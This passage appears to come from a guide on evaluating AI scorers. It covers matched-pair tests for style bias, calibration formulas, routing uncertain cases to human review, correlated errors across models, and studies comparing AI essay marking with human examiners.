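Comparing different submissions can't reliably show whether a scorer reacts to an irrelevant feature. On ASAP 2.0, for example, essay length correlated at 0.71 with the human scores and at 0.47 with Llama 3.1 70B's scores. On ELLIPSE, the correlations were 0.18 for the human scores and 0.33 for the model's. We can't tell from these correlations whether the human raters or the model rewarded length itself, because students with more to say also write longer essays.

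A matched-pair test compares two versions of each submission that differ only in one feature the criteria ignore, such as length, fluency, dialect or layout. Someone other than the editor should check that the edits did not change the substance. The AI then scores each version in a separate request.

Some decisions will change because of run-to-run noise, but noise should favour each version about equally often. The evaluator can therefore estimate the effect on decisions as

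net effect = share of pairs where only version A passes − share where only version B passes

If the AI will compare live submissions side by side, the evaluator should test the pairs that way too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that side-by-side comparison makes dialect bias worse.

Jadhav and colleagues ran a small matched-pair test on answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They wrote 60 good answers and then made three versions of each, one in informal language, one with non-native phrasing and one with grammar errors. The prompt told two models to judge only the content and not to penalise style. The table shows how many points the essays lost after each edit, on a scale of 1 to 10.

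| Edit | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same edits had little effect on mathematics and programming answers, where a model can check whether the solution is right. Each figure in the table comes from only 20 essays, and both models are now old. Rewriting an argument in slang may also make it less clear, so some of the penalty may be fair.

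### Confident and hesitant versions of 504 papers

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, ran a much larger test with newer models. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference that had accepted half of them. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each paper: one with phrasing typical of native English writers, one with phrasing typical of non-native writers, one expressing high confidence and one expressing low confidence. All four were meant to be grammatical and keep the scientific content unchanged. Because the same AI wrote all four, any preference for AI-written text should affect them all.

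Six models reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating above 4.5 as an acceptance. Native versus non-native phrasing had no significant effect on any model's overall ratings, but confidence had a significant effect on all six models' ratings.

| Model | High-confidence version rated higher | Low-confidence version rated higher | Only high-confidence version accepted | Only low-confidence version accepted |
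|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

The net effect on decisions was 18 percentage points for Claude and 5 for Gemini. Most of Gemini's changed decisions were probably noise, since 22% of its decisions also changed between the native and non-native versions, almost equally in both directions. Gemma and Qwen changed hardly any decisions, but only because they rated nearly every paper well above the threshold. With a higher threshold, the higher scores they gave confident writing would have changed many more decisions.

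Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared the models' ratings of the original papers with those of ICLR's human reviewers. They held out one reviewer per paper, averaged the others' scores, and measured how close the held-out reviewer and the AI each came to that average. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and the held-out reviewers scored 0.835. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the human reviewers than the other models did, but its decisions also depended most on confident wording.

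These results are compatible because the effect of style is small compared with the usual gap between Claude and the reviewers. Claude's average rating was 4.58 for the high-confidence versions and 4.17 for the low-confidence ones, a difference of about 5% of the scale. Its average distance from the human average was about 12%. The small shift changed many decisions because Claude's ratings clustered near the threshold.

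The 0.882 is also less impressive than it sounds, because it measures closeness to the other reviewers' scores, not the ability to tell good papers from bad ones. If a single reviewer's reliability is below 0.5, a program that gave every paper the average rating would come closer to the other reviewers than a held-out human would, since the human's score contains more noise. Claude separated papers better than such a program would, rating an accepted paper above a rejected one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for chance.

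The confidence effect looks more like a penalty for hedging than a reward for boldness. The low-confidence versions contained 13.6 hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the high-confidence versions. Adding hedges to the high-confidence versions lowered the ratings from all three models tested. Adding emphatic words such as "clearly" to the low-confidence versions lowered their ratings further. Claude rated the original papers slightly higher than the high-confidence versions, so sounding more certain would not have improved most authors' ratings from Claude.

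No human reviewers rated the rewritten papers, so the study can't show whether people would have been less sensitive to hedging. However, a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same research lower when its English seems non-native. Applicants may also write their submissions to influence the scorer.

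### When style is part of quality

Panels often value good writing, so a scorer that responds to style may be working as intended. Hedging can also change the substance, because "X causes Y" and "X may cause Y" are different claims. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep each claim equally strong, but it did not always do so. In one of their examples, the model changed a method that works "while preserving" a paper's content to one that works "while seeking to preserve" it, which is a weaker claim. Some of the penalty for low confidence may therefore have been deserved.

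Separate scores for each criterion help distinguish fair reactions to style from unfair ones. Four of the six models gave the native-style versions higher marks for clarity, and their overall ratings did not change significantly. That is reasonable if clarity is one of the criteria. But all six gave the high-confidence versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, even though the experiments and results were the same.

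An organisation can settle most of these disputes by deciding in advance which features of style count, under which criterion and for how many marks. A research funder might use criteria like these:

- Clarity (10 marks): can a specialist follow the proposal on a first reading? Don't deduct marks for unidiomatic English if the meaning is clear.
- Soundness (50 marks): will the proposed method answer the question? Judge the design and evidence, however confidently the applicant describes them.
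- Importance (40 marks): how much would a successful result matter to the field? Ignore the quality of the writing.

In a matched-pair test under these criteria, making the English less idiomatic without obscuring the meaning should leave all three marks unchanged, apart from run-to-run noise. A version of the proposal that is harder to follow could lose up to 10 marks for clarity but none for soundness or importance.

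An English exam that marks grammar should state the standard it expects from learners at the level being tested. Scoring rules may also need to cover names, since a well-known backer might matter to an investor but not to a funder that judges applications anonymously. When Camuffo and colleagues told GPT-4o that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed a business model, its assessment was 12 to 13 percentage points more favourable than when they named an unknown backer. A funder that doesn't want this effect should remove the names.

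Criteria alone may not stop style from affecting scores, since the models in Jadhav and colleagues' test marked essays down for style despite clear instructions not to. Instructions can more easily create a preference than remove one. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give substantial weight to linguistic style, it rated the native-style version higher for 44% of papers and the non-native one higher for 10%. With the ordinary prompt, the figures for the same papers were 17% and 21%. An organisation should therefore test its matched pairs with the exact prompt it plans to use, and repeat the test whenever it changes the wording.

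## Adjusting AI scores to a panel and combining several scorers

An AI scorer may rank submissions much as a panel does but mark them more harshly or use a narrower range of scores. A formula applied after scoring can often correct this. Other errors vary from one submission to the next, and no single formula removes them. The organisation can address these by sending doubtful cases to people or averaging several scorers.

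### Matching the panel's mean and spread

Calibration starts with a set of submissions that several experts have each scored independently. The set should resemble the submissions the AI will score and cover the whole range of quality. The evaluator fits the adjustment on, say, 100 of 150 submissions and checks it on the other 50, because a formula usually fits the data that produced it better than new data.

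Suppose the AI's scores have a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 5, while the panel's have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. This formula gives the AI's scores the panel's mean and spread:

adjusted score = 60 + 2 × (AI score − 68)

An AI score of 73 becomes 70, and 63 becomes 50. The adjusted scores are no longer too lenient, and they are as spread out as the panel's.

The formula also doubles the run-to-run noise. A standard deviation of 1.5 marks between runs on the same essay becomes 3. This doesn't change who passes, provided the cut score moves with the scale, because every score's distance from the cut doubles too. But students receive less stable marks, and bringing the noise back down to 1.5 would require averaging four runs.

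If the AI ranks two essays in the wrong order, the adjustment leaves them in that order. For example, if the AI gives 70 to an essay the panel scored 58, and 66 to one the panel scored 64, the adjusted scores are 64 and 56. The weaker essay is still ahead, now by 8 marks instead of 4.

The adjustment's multiplier and difference in means are both estimates. If the AI's scores correlate at 0.6 with the panel's, 100 submissions give a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.3 for the multiplier, and of plus or minus about 1.6 marks for the difference in means.

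### Predicting the panel's score instead

Regression asks what score the panel would probably have given. It multiplies the stretch by the correlation between the two sets of scores, here 0.6:

predicted panel score = 60 + 0.6 × 2 × (AI score − 68)

The table compares four options, assuming bell-shaped scores. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error against the panel.

| Adjustment | An AI score of 78 becomes | Typical error | Share of submissions above 75 |
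|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 11.4 | 8.1% |
| Subtract 8 | 70 | 8.1 | 0.1% |
| Match mean and spread | 80 | 8.9 | 6.7% |
| Regression | 72 | 8.0 | 0.6% |

Regression has the smallest error because it discounts extreme scores, which are partly luck. But it pulls all scores towards the middle. The panel would put 6.7% of submissions above 75, so if 75 is the mark for a distinction, regression would remove most of the distinctions. Matching the spread keeps the number of distinctions right but makes the errors in individual marks larger. If a fixed number of prizes goes to the highest scorers, the choice of method makes no difference, because all four options keep the ranking the same.

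Sunkavalli tested several adjustments on the Brazilian essays. Without adjustment, the twelve models' typical error was 191 points on the 1,000-point scale. Subtracting each model's average error cut this to 167 with only 10 human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. A method Sunkavalli calls linear equating cut it to 154, while matching the whole distribution of scores cut it only to 178.

"Linear equating" normally means matching the mean and spread, but the error of 154 looks like the result of regression. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the models' correlations with them averaged 0.515. With those values, the typical error would be 154 for regression and 177 for matching the mean and spread. Restoring the full spread would therefore be expected to produce nearly all of the 178 error that Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting.

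Calibration helped most with pass/fail decisions, but many were still wrong afterward. With a cut score of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite initially failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were passing. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

An adjustment is valid only for the set-up that produced it. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the change in severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations across models. A new model version also needs a new calibration. Scoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts in marks at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

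### When scorers see different submissions

Comparing scorers' averages shows who is harsher if everyone scores the same submissions. But in a real exam, Ana may mark one batch and Ben another. If Ana's marks average 55 and Ben's 65, either Ana is harsher or her batch was weaker.

Many-facet Rasch models separate these explanations by estimating the quality of each submission and the severity of each scorer together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version for ratings of summaries:

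log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the submission, ρ the severity of the scorer, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ the difficulty of the step from score c to the next one up. Suppose θ is 1, and δ and τ are both 0. A lenient scorer (ρ = −0.5) will choose the higher of two adjacent scores 82% of the time, since the odds are e^1.5, or 4.5 to 1. A harsh scorer (ρ = 0.5) will choose it 62% of the time.

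With these estimates, the evaluator can work out what score a marker of average severity would have given each submission. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of second-language writing, calls this score the "fair average".

The model can compare Ana and Ben only if they score some of the same submissions, or if each shares some with a third scorer. An AI that scores everything can easily supply this link, but any difference in how it treats the two batches will then show up as a difference between Ana and Ben. Severity estimates can also be compared only if they come from the same fitted model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits people and AI models separately, so its results can't show which group is harsher. Sunkavalli fitted the two groups together and set the human severity at zero.

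Rasch models assume that a scorer is equally severe with every submission, so they will fit poorly if an AI scores weak essays too high and strong ones too low. *Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that evaluators should treat poor fit as information about the scorers or the criteria, rather than adjusting the model until the fit improves.

An evaluator also cannot rely on a severity estimate from another task. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve models scored more harshly than the human reference, but in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) the language model scored more leniently than both the human raters and an older machine-learning system.

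### Whether confidence predicts being right

An evaluator who could tell when an AI scorer was likely to be wrong could pass those cases to a person. The evaluator can ask the model for its confidence, or run it several times on the same case and measure how often the verdicts match. "Calibrated" can describe this confidence as well as adjusted scores, and a model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right.

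In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with seven open models. The models decided whether science answers met individual items in a mark scheme, and were right about three-quarters of the time. The researchers grouped the verdicts by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.166 for stated confidence and 0.229 for agreement across five runs, which takes five times as much computation.

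A model's confidence can closely match its accuracy overall without helping to identify doubtful cases. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is equally confident in its right and wrong verdicts. One test is how often a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so chance would give 50%. For the larger models, the figure was 61% to 64% with stated confidence and only 54% to 56% with self-agreement.

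Self-agreement did so badly because the models nearly always agreed with themselves, with all five runs matching in 89.5% of cases. Even if every split vote had been wrong, about one in six unanimous verdicts must also have been wrong. An organisation that accepted a 10% error rate could have used the larger models' stated confidence to automate 31% of verdicts on one dataset, 17% on another and 4% on the third. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator should check this on marked submissions before relying on a confidence threshold.

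### Sending uncertain cases to people

In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) had more success with repeated runs, especially when the runs came from different models. Three small OpenAI models each scored 46 students' answers to 130 questions from a programming course, 20 times per answer. The system took the most common score, but sent the answer to a person if fewer than 70% of the runs had given that score.

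The researchers simulated human review by replacing each uncertain score with one from a grader chosen at random from the four who had already graded the answers. With the three models combined, 70–90% of students' grades fell within the range that the human graders would have given. On the four assignments not used to set the threshold, 84% to 91% did, and no grade was more than 0.4 points outside the range on a ten-point scale. Without review, the same combination of models missed the range by up to 3.2 points. With review, graders still saved 26% to 58% of their time on most of these four assignments.

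The single models did worse with the same threshold because they were often consistently wrong. Combining them exposed some of these errors because different models were less likely to make the same confident mistake.

In a later analysis, Korthals and colleagues used GPT-5 alone and a mixed group of GPT-5, Codestral and Llama 3.3 70B, with seven runs per model. The table shows how many of the 46 students' course grades fell inside the human range.

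| Method | Grades in range | Grading time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 34 (74%) | all |
| GPT-5, most common of seven scores | 36 (78%) | all |
| GPT-5 with human review | 40 (87%) | 93% |
| Mixed group, most common score | 11 (24%) | all |
| Mixed group with human review | 44 (96%) | about 40% |

The mixed group graded poorly because Codestral and Llama lowered its scores, but it was good at flagging answers for human review. Many more answers went to people because those two models disagreed with GPT-5.

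Korthals and colleagues suggest that models like GPT-5 might remove the need for human oversight of grading. GPT-5's unreviewed grades for 10 of the 46 students fell outside the range of the human graders' grades, though by no more than 0.6 points. The results with review make the system look better than it is, because the replacement scores came from the same people whose grades defined the range. If the system had sent every answer to review, nearly every grade would have fallen inside the range. A stricter test would take the replacement scores from one grader and the range from the others.

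A threshold also misses errors that the AI makes with confidence. An organisation that uses one should have people blind-mark a random sample of the cases it did not send to review. That sample can also show whether the system refers some groups of students more often than others, which Korthals and colleagues did not formally test.

### How much averaging several scorers helps

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose each of k scorers has errors with a standard deviation of σ, and any two scorers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors is kσ², plus k(k − 1)ρσ² for the overlap between pairs. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

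σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding scorers shrinks only the second term. With σ = 5 marks and five scorers, the average has an error standard deviation of 4.1 if the errors correlate at 0.6 and 2.6 if they correlate at 0.1. No number of scorers could bring these below 3.9 and 1.6. By the same formula, k scorers do as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is 1.5 for the five scorers at 0.6 and 3.6 at 0.1.

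The organisation needs to calibrate each scorer before averaging their scores. Otherwise a model that uses a wide range of marks will influence the average more than one that uses a narrow range.

Several recent studies measured how much different models share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models from seven companies or model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models picked the better of two answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

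| Study | Models | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.13–0.28, depending on the subset | 3.5 |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | 20 | about 0.65 | 1.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The résumé figure is probably too high. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured each model's error against a human rating, so any mistake in that rating counts as an error shared by all the models. If the human rating contained as much random error as each model's rating, the models' measured errors would have a correlation of 0.5 even if their actual errors were independent. Kohli's figure is more trustworthy because the benchmark was the majority view of 100 people. None of the four tasks is essay marking, so an organisation should measure the correlation on its own calibration set.

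Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. In Kohli's study, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, so combining better models may add less variety, and an applicant whom one model underrates may score no better with another.

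A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. Kohli's nine models reached 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% accuracy on three datasets by majority vote, while the best single model on each reached 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same with 15 models, whose vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Weaker models that share a mistake can outvote a stronger one. The comparison slightly favours the single model because the researchers chose it after seeing the answers, but an organisation with a calibration set can choose its best model in much the same way.

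Unanimous agreement among models is also weak evidence that they are right. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent models of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when all nine agreed.

### Adding a model or adding a human

People's errors seem to be less correlated. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies error correlations of 0.08 to 0.17. But the majority human view defined the right answer, so mistakes that most people made weren't counted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though not on the questions its models answered.

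Suppose an AI scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks. Averaging its scores with those of a second, equally accurate model reduces this to 4.5 if the two models' errors correlate at 0.6. Averaging its scores with those of an equally accurate human reduces it to 3.7 if the human's errors correlate with the AI's at only 0.1. With these correlations, averaging one AI and one human gives a smaller standard deviation than averaging any number of equally accurate models.

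The advantage depends on the human being reasonably accurate. If the human's errors have a standard deviation of 7, the simple average has an error of 4.5, the same as with the second model. The advantage also depends on the correlation of 0.1, which is assumed because these studies did not measure how far people share errors with models when they score the same submissions. An evaluator can estimate this correlation from the calibration set by comparing the AI's errors with one panel member's, using the average of the other members as the benchmark for both. Errors in the benchmark will raise the estimate, so the benchmark needs several members.

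The human must also score without seeing the AI's scores. If anchoring on them raises the correlation to 0.6, an equally accurate human adds no more than the second model and costs far more.

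## Essay and exam marking: AI compared with human markers

Human examiners also give different marks to the same essay, so an AI scorer's results mean little without figures for people marking similar work. England's exam boards collect a huge amount of this data because they check their examiners during marking.

### How consistently examiners mark

Most of the checks use answers that senior examiners have already marked. The board mixes these answers, known as seeds, into each examiner's work. They typically make up about 5% of it, and examiners don't know which answers they are. If an examiner's mark is too far from the senior examiners' "definitive" mark, the board may give guidance, retrain the examiner or stop them from marking. For long answers, some boards instead have two examiners mark the same answer without seeing each other's marks. According to Ofqual, examiners have on average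 10 years' experience of examining and 20 of teaching.

In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million of these checks from summer 2017 to estimate how often candidates get the grade that the definitive marks would give them. For each question, they calculated the average and spread of the differences between examiners' marks and the definitive marks. They added these up across the whole exam paper, assuming that errors on different questions are independent, and worked out how often the total error would move a script across a grade boundary.

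How often a script gets the right grade depends on the width of the grades as well as the quality of the marking. Suppose the total error on a paper has a standard deviation of 4 marks and each grade covers 10 marks. A script in the middle of a grade gets the right grade 79% of the time and one on a boundary about 50% of the time. The average across the whole grade is 68%. If each grade covered 20 marks, the average would be 84%. Combining three of the original papers triples the width of the grades but increases the spread of the errors only by a factor of √3, which raises the average from 68% to 82%.

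For whole qualifications, the probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.52 for one in English language and literature to 0.96 for one in mathematics. The probability of receiving either that grade or one next to it was above 0.95 for every qualification. The probability of receiving the definitive grade was lower for single papers. Rhead and colleagues' figures imply averages of about 0.88 for mathematics papers, 0.64 for psychology and 0.51 for history.

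Mathematics papers consist mostly of short questions with a correct answer, whereas two good examiners can legitimately disagree about an essay's mark. The boards record only one definitive mark per answer, so these figures count every legitimate alternative as an error and make essay marking look less accurate than it is. The figures also depend on which answers the boards choose as seeds, since easy ones would make the examiners look more accurate.

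Human markers can also treat comparable cases differently when candidates choose their questions. On one of 15 older exam papers that the researchers analysed separately, examiners marked one optional question an average of 2.5 marks too harshly and the alternative 1.2 marks too leniently. Two candidates who wrote equally good answers could therefore finish 3.7 marks apart because they chose different questions.

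To compare an AI scorer directly with examiners, an evaluator could run it on the same seeds and calculate its probability of giving the definitive grade. The studies of AI marking below used other measures. England also has no figures from live marking by AI alone, which Ofqual's rules don't allow.

### Agreement across 65 studies

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Forty reported quadratic weighted kappas, which ranged from −0.10 to 0.97. Excluding extremes, the researchers put the typical range at 0.30 to 0.80. Correlations typically fell in the same range.

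This range covers published results and does not estimate how well a typical AI scorer agrees with people. Some studies reported only their best result, while others reported dozens, so Li, Chen and colleagues did not calculate an average. Changing the prompt alone can move a result across much of the range. In one of the studies, adding sample essays to the prompt raised ChatGPT's kappa from 0.14 to 0.53 and Google Bard's from −0.10 to 0.32.

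The synthesis also provides little evidence about how well current models mark subject knowledge. Fifty-five of the 65 studies used language-learning tasks, and only seven used essays that tested subject knowledge. GPT-4 appeared in 32 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, while Claude appeared in five and Gemini in three.

### Undergraduate essays at three universities

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026 by a project led by the University of Cambridge, is the largest test of recent models on university essays. It used 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for formal assessment between 2022 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each essay out of 100, and the researchers combined the three marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. They compared the combined mark with the official mark using the five UK degree bands (First,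 Upper Second, Lower Second, Third and Fail).

| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average difference in marks | Quadratic weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

These results may be slightly better than the models would achieve on new essays, because the researchers used 153 of the essays to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model, then included those essays in the final results.

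OpRaise concluded that the band agreement was too low for any use of AI marking, but it gave no figure for what would be enough. It also had no second, independent human mark for each essay. Suppose two people mark essays with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 4 marks. If the marks are spread evenly across 10-mark bands, the two markers will differ by 4.5 marks on average and agree on the band 57% of the time. Compared with this hypothetical second marker, the AI did about as well at Cambridge, slightly worse at Nottingham and much worse at Manchester Metropolitan.

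According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that the universities' results differ because of the range of grades. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where students wrote all the essays in invigilated exams, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all were coursework. A narrow range makes it easier to match the band. But it normally lowers kappa and correlation, and Cambridge had the highest figures for both, so something else must have contributed. Exam essays may be easier for the models to mark, or the official marks at Cambridge may have been more reliable.

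Variation between runs explains little of the disagreement between the models and human markers. When each model re-marked 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human markers, with a kappa above 0.74 for every pair of models. But all three put an essay in the same band only 56% of the time, so for the other 44%, the university's choice of model could have changed the student's degree band.

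### Why AI marks bunch in the middle

All three models gave the best essays lower marks than people did and the weakest essays higher ones. On average, the models marked an essay several marks lower if its human mark was 75 and several marks higher if it was 50. Model and human marks matched, on average, in the upper 50s to low 60s. OpRaise also measured the spread of each model's marks relative to that of the human marks, with 1 meaning an equal spread. The figures ranged from 0.47 for Gemini on the Cambridge essays to 0.82 for Claude on the Nottingham ones.

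AI marks often bunch together, but not always in the middle of the scale. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models*, had five models mark 67 Italian psychology projects out of 30. The human marks averaged 26.3, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 29.1, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so nearly every student came close to full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks were similar. DeepSeek Prover v2's average was within half a mark of the human average, but its marks barely correlated with the human marks. GPT-4 and Mistral Small 3.1 also agreed poorly with the human markers. The university had not recorded which of its two markers gave each mark, so nobody can tell how well the two agreed with each other.

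*Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026) also found that AI marks were higher and less varied than human marks on 92 argumentative essays by Korean 9th-grade students. The systems were ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot with GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them received sample essays first. The human markers agreed well with one another, as did the AI systems, but the two groups agreed only moderately with each other. No system came closest to the human scores on every trait.

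As with the Brazilian essays, noise in the human marks makes the AI marks look more bunched than they are. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.6, a perfect marker's scores would have only √0.6, or 77%, of the human marks' spread and would correlate with them at 0.77. Claude's marks at Nottingham had at least that much spread. Gemini's marks at Cambridge were much more bunched than this much noise would explain, and all three rank correlations in the OpRaise table are below 0.77.

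Bunching of marks around the average matters most to students near the top and bottom boundaries. Suppose human marks have an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 8, so that 16% of essays get 70 or more and earn a First. An AI with the same average but a standard deviation of 4 would give Firsts to only 2%.

OpRaise told the models what distribution of marks to expect and warned them not to bunch the marks together, but even the best prompts did not solve the problem. Stretching the marks afterwards with the kind of calibration formula described earlier would restore the number of Firsts. But at Manchester Metropolitan, a rank correlation of 0.36 means that many of those Firsts would go to students the examiners did not choose.

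### Whether AI favours long essays or short ones

OpRaise found that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences, used a wider vocabulary or had more words that connect ideas. These relationships were small, and vocabulary had the strongest one with the combined marks. The human marks were almost unrelated to any of these features.

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*. They had six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout) score 3,352 essays by US school students and 1,917 by undergraduates learning English. The models tended to give short, underdeveloped essays higher scores than the human markers did, and to give longer essays with small language errors lower scores. On one of the school tasks, every essay with the top human score contained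 at least one error that grammar-checking software could detect. The human markers had overlooked these errors, but the models' feedback often mentioned them.

Both results can be true because each study compared the models with its own human markers. In the US school essays, human scores rose steeply with length. A model that gives only moderate credit for length will seem to score short essays too high there, but will seem biased towards long essays at a university whose markers ignore length. The earlier study of prompts found both patterns with one model, Llama 3.1 70B, on two sets of essays.

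Neither study ran a matched-pair test, so neither can show that length itself caused the difference.

### One AI and two human markers

How well an AI appears to mark can depend on which human marker it is compared with. In *Can AI Grade Like a Human?*, Zacharis and Papadakis (2025) had two people and an AI system mark 91 essays from teacher-education courses at two Greek universities. The AI's kappa was 0.367 with one marker, which many researchers would call fair agreement, and 0.017 with the other, which is barely better than chance.

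Zacharis and Papadakis attribute this to a lack of standardisation in human marking. But the two human markers agreed closely with each other (intraclass correlation 0.884). Much of the contrast probably comes from using ordinary kappa, which counts near misses as full disagreements.

Suppose Ana always gives one mark less than Ben, and an AI gives the same mark as Ben on half the essays and two marks more on the rest. The AI agrees exactly with Ben 50% of the time and never with Ana, although Ana and Ben rank the essays in the same order. In the Greek study, the AI's marks averaged 2.71 points above one human marker's and 3.32 above the other's, so one marker was about 0.6 points harsher than the other on average.

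The AI's intraclass correlations with the two markers, 0.406 and 0.279, were closer together than its kappa values. By this measure, the AI agreed poorly with both markers, and far less than they agreed with each other. If the university had used only one marker and reported only kappa, its conclusion about the AI would have depended on which marker it chose.

### Why results differ so much

Much of the variation comes from whether the system was trained on marked answers to the question it is scoring. A trained scoring engine has learned from hundreds or thousands of them how strict the markers are and how much of the scale they use. A general model given only a prompt has to infer this from the mark scheme and perhaps a few examples.

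On one set of school essays in Mathew and colleagues' study, Llama 3's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the human scores, but a quadratic weighted kappa below 0.30. Quadratic weighted kappa equals the correlation when two sets of scores have the same average and spread, so most of the difference must come from severity and spread. Calibrating Llama 3's scores to match the human average and spread would have raised its kappa to about 0.57. The two human markers reached 0.72, so calibration alone would have closed more than half the gap.

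Training has disadvantages too. Williamson notes that any system trained on human-marked answers may learn the markers' biases. Experts can fully explain how the oldest kind of engine reaches a mark, because its designers choose the features it uses, such as sentence structure, but they can't do this for engines built on neural networks or language models trained further on marked scripts. People must also mark some answers to a new exam question before a system can be trained on it.

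The type of question also matters. On the short written answers in Kim and colleagues' study, ChatGPT agreed with each instructor only somewhat less than the instructors agreed with each other. This gap was several times larger on the Greek essays. The two studies involved different students and criteria, so comparing them can't prove that question type was the cause, but human examiners' results in England follow the same pattern.

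Newer models may not always agree better with human markers. Li, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually agreed with people better than GPT-3.5 did, but Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement between generations. GPT-5 mini had smaller errors than GPT-4.1 on the US school essays but larger ones on the English learners' essays. Llama 4 Scout did worse than earlier Llama models on the school essays and better on the learners' essays. Their comparison is a weak test of progress because GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout are not the strongest models of their generations.

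The three models in OpRaise are the newest in any of these marking studies, but Anthropic has released several later versions of Opus, which may mark differently.

### Automated scoring of Texas state tests

Since December 2023, an automated engine has scored written answers on Texas's school tests, known as STAAR. It scores millions of answers, and schools can challenge the results. The engine is of the trained kind, and the Texas Education Agency told The Austin Chronicle that it is distinct from generative AI such as ChatGPT. Its results therefore can't show how well a prompted language model would score answers, but the arrangements around it, including the option to challenge scores, could be used with either kind of system.

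Texas turned to automated scoring mainly to save money. It had added many more written questions to its tests, and people take a long time to score them. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

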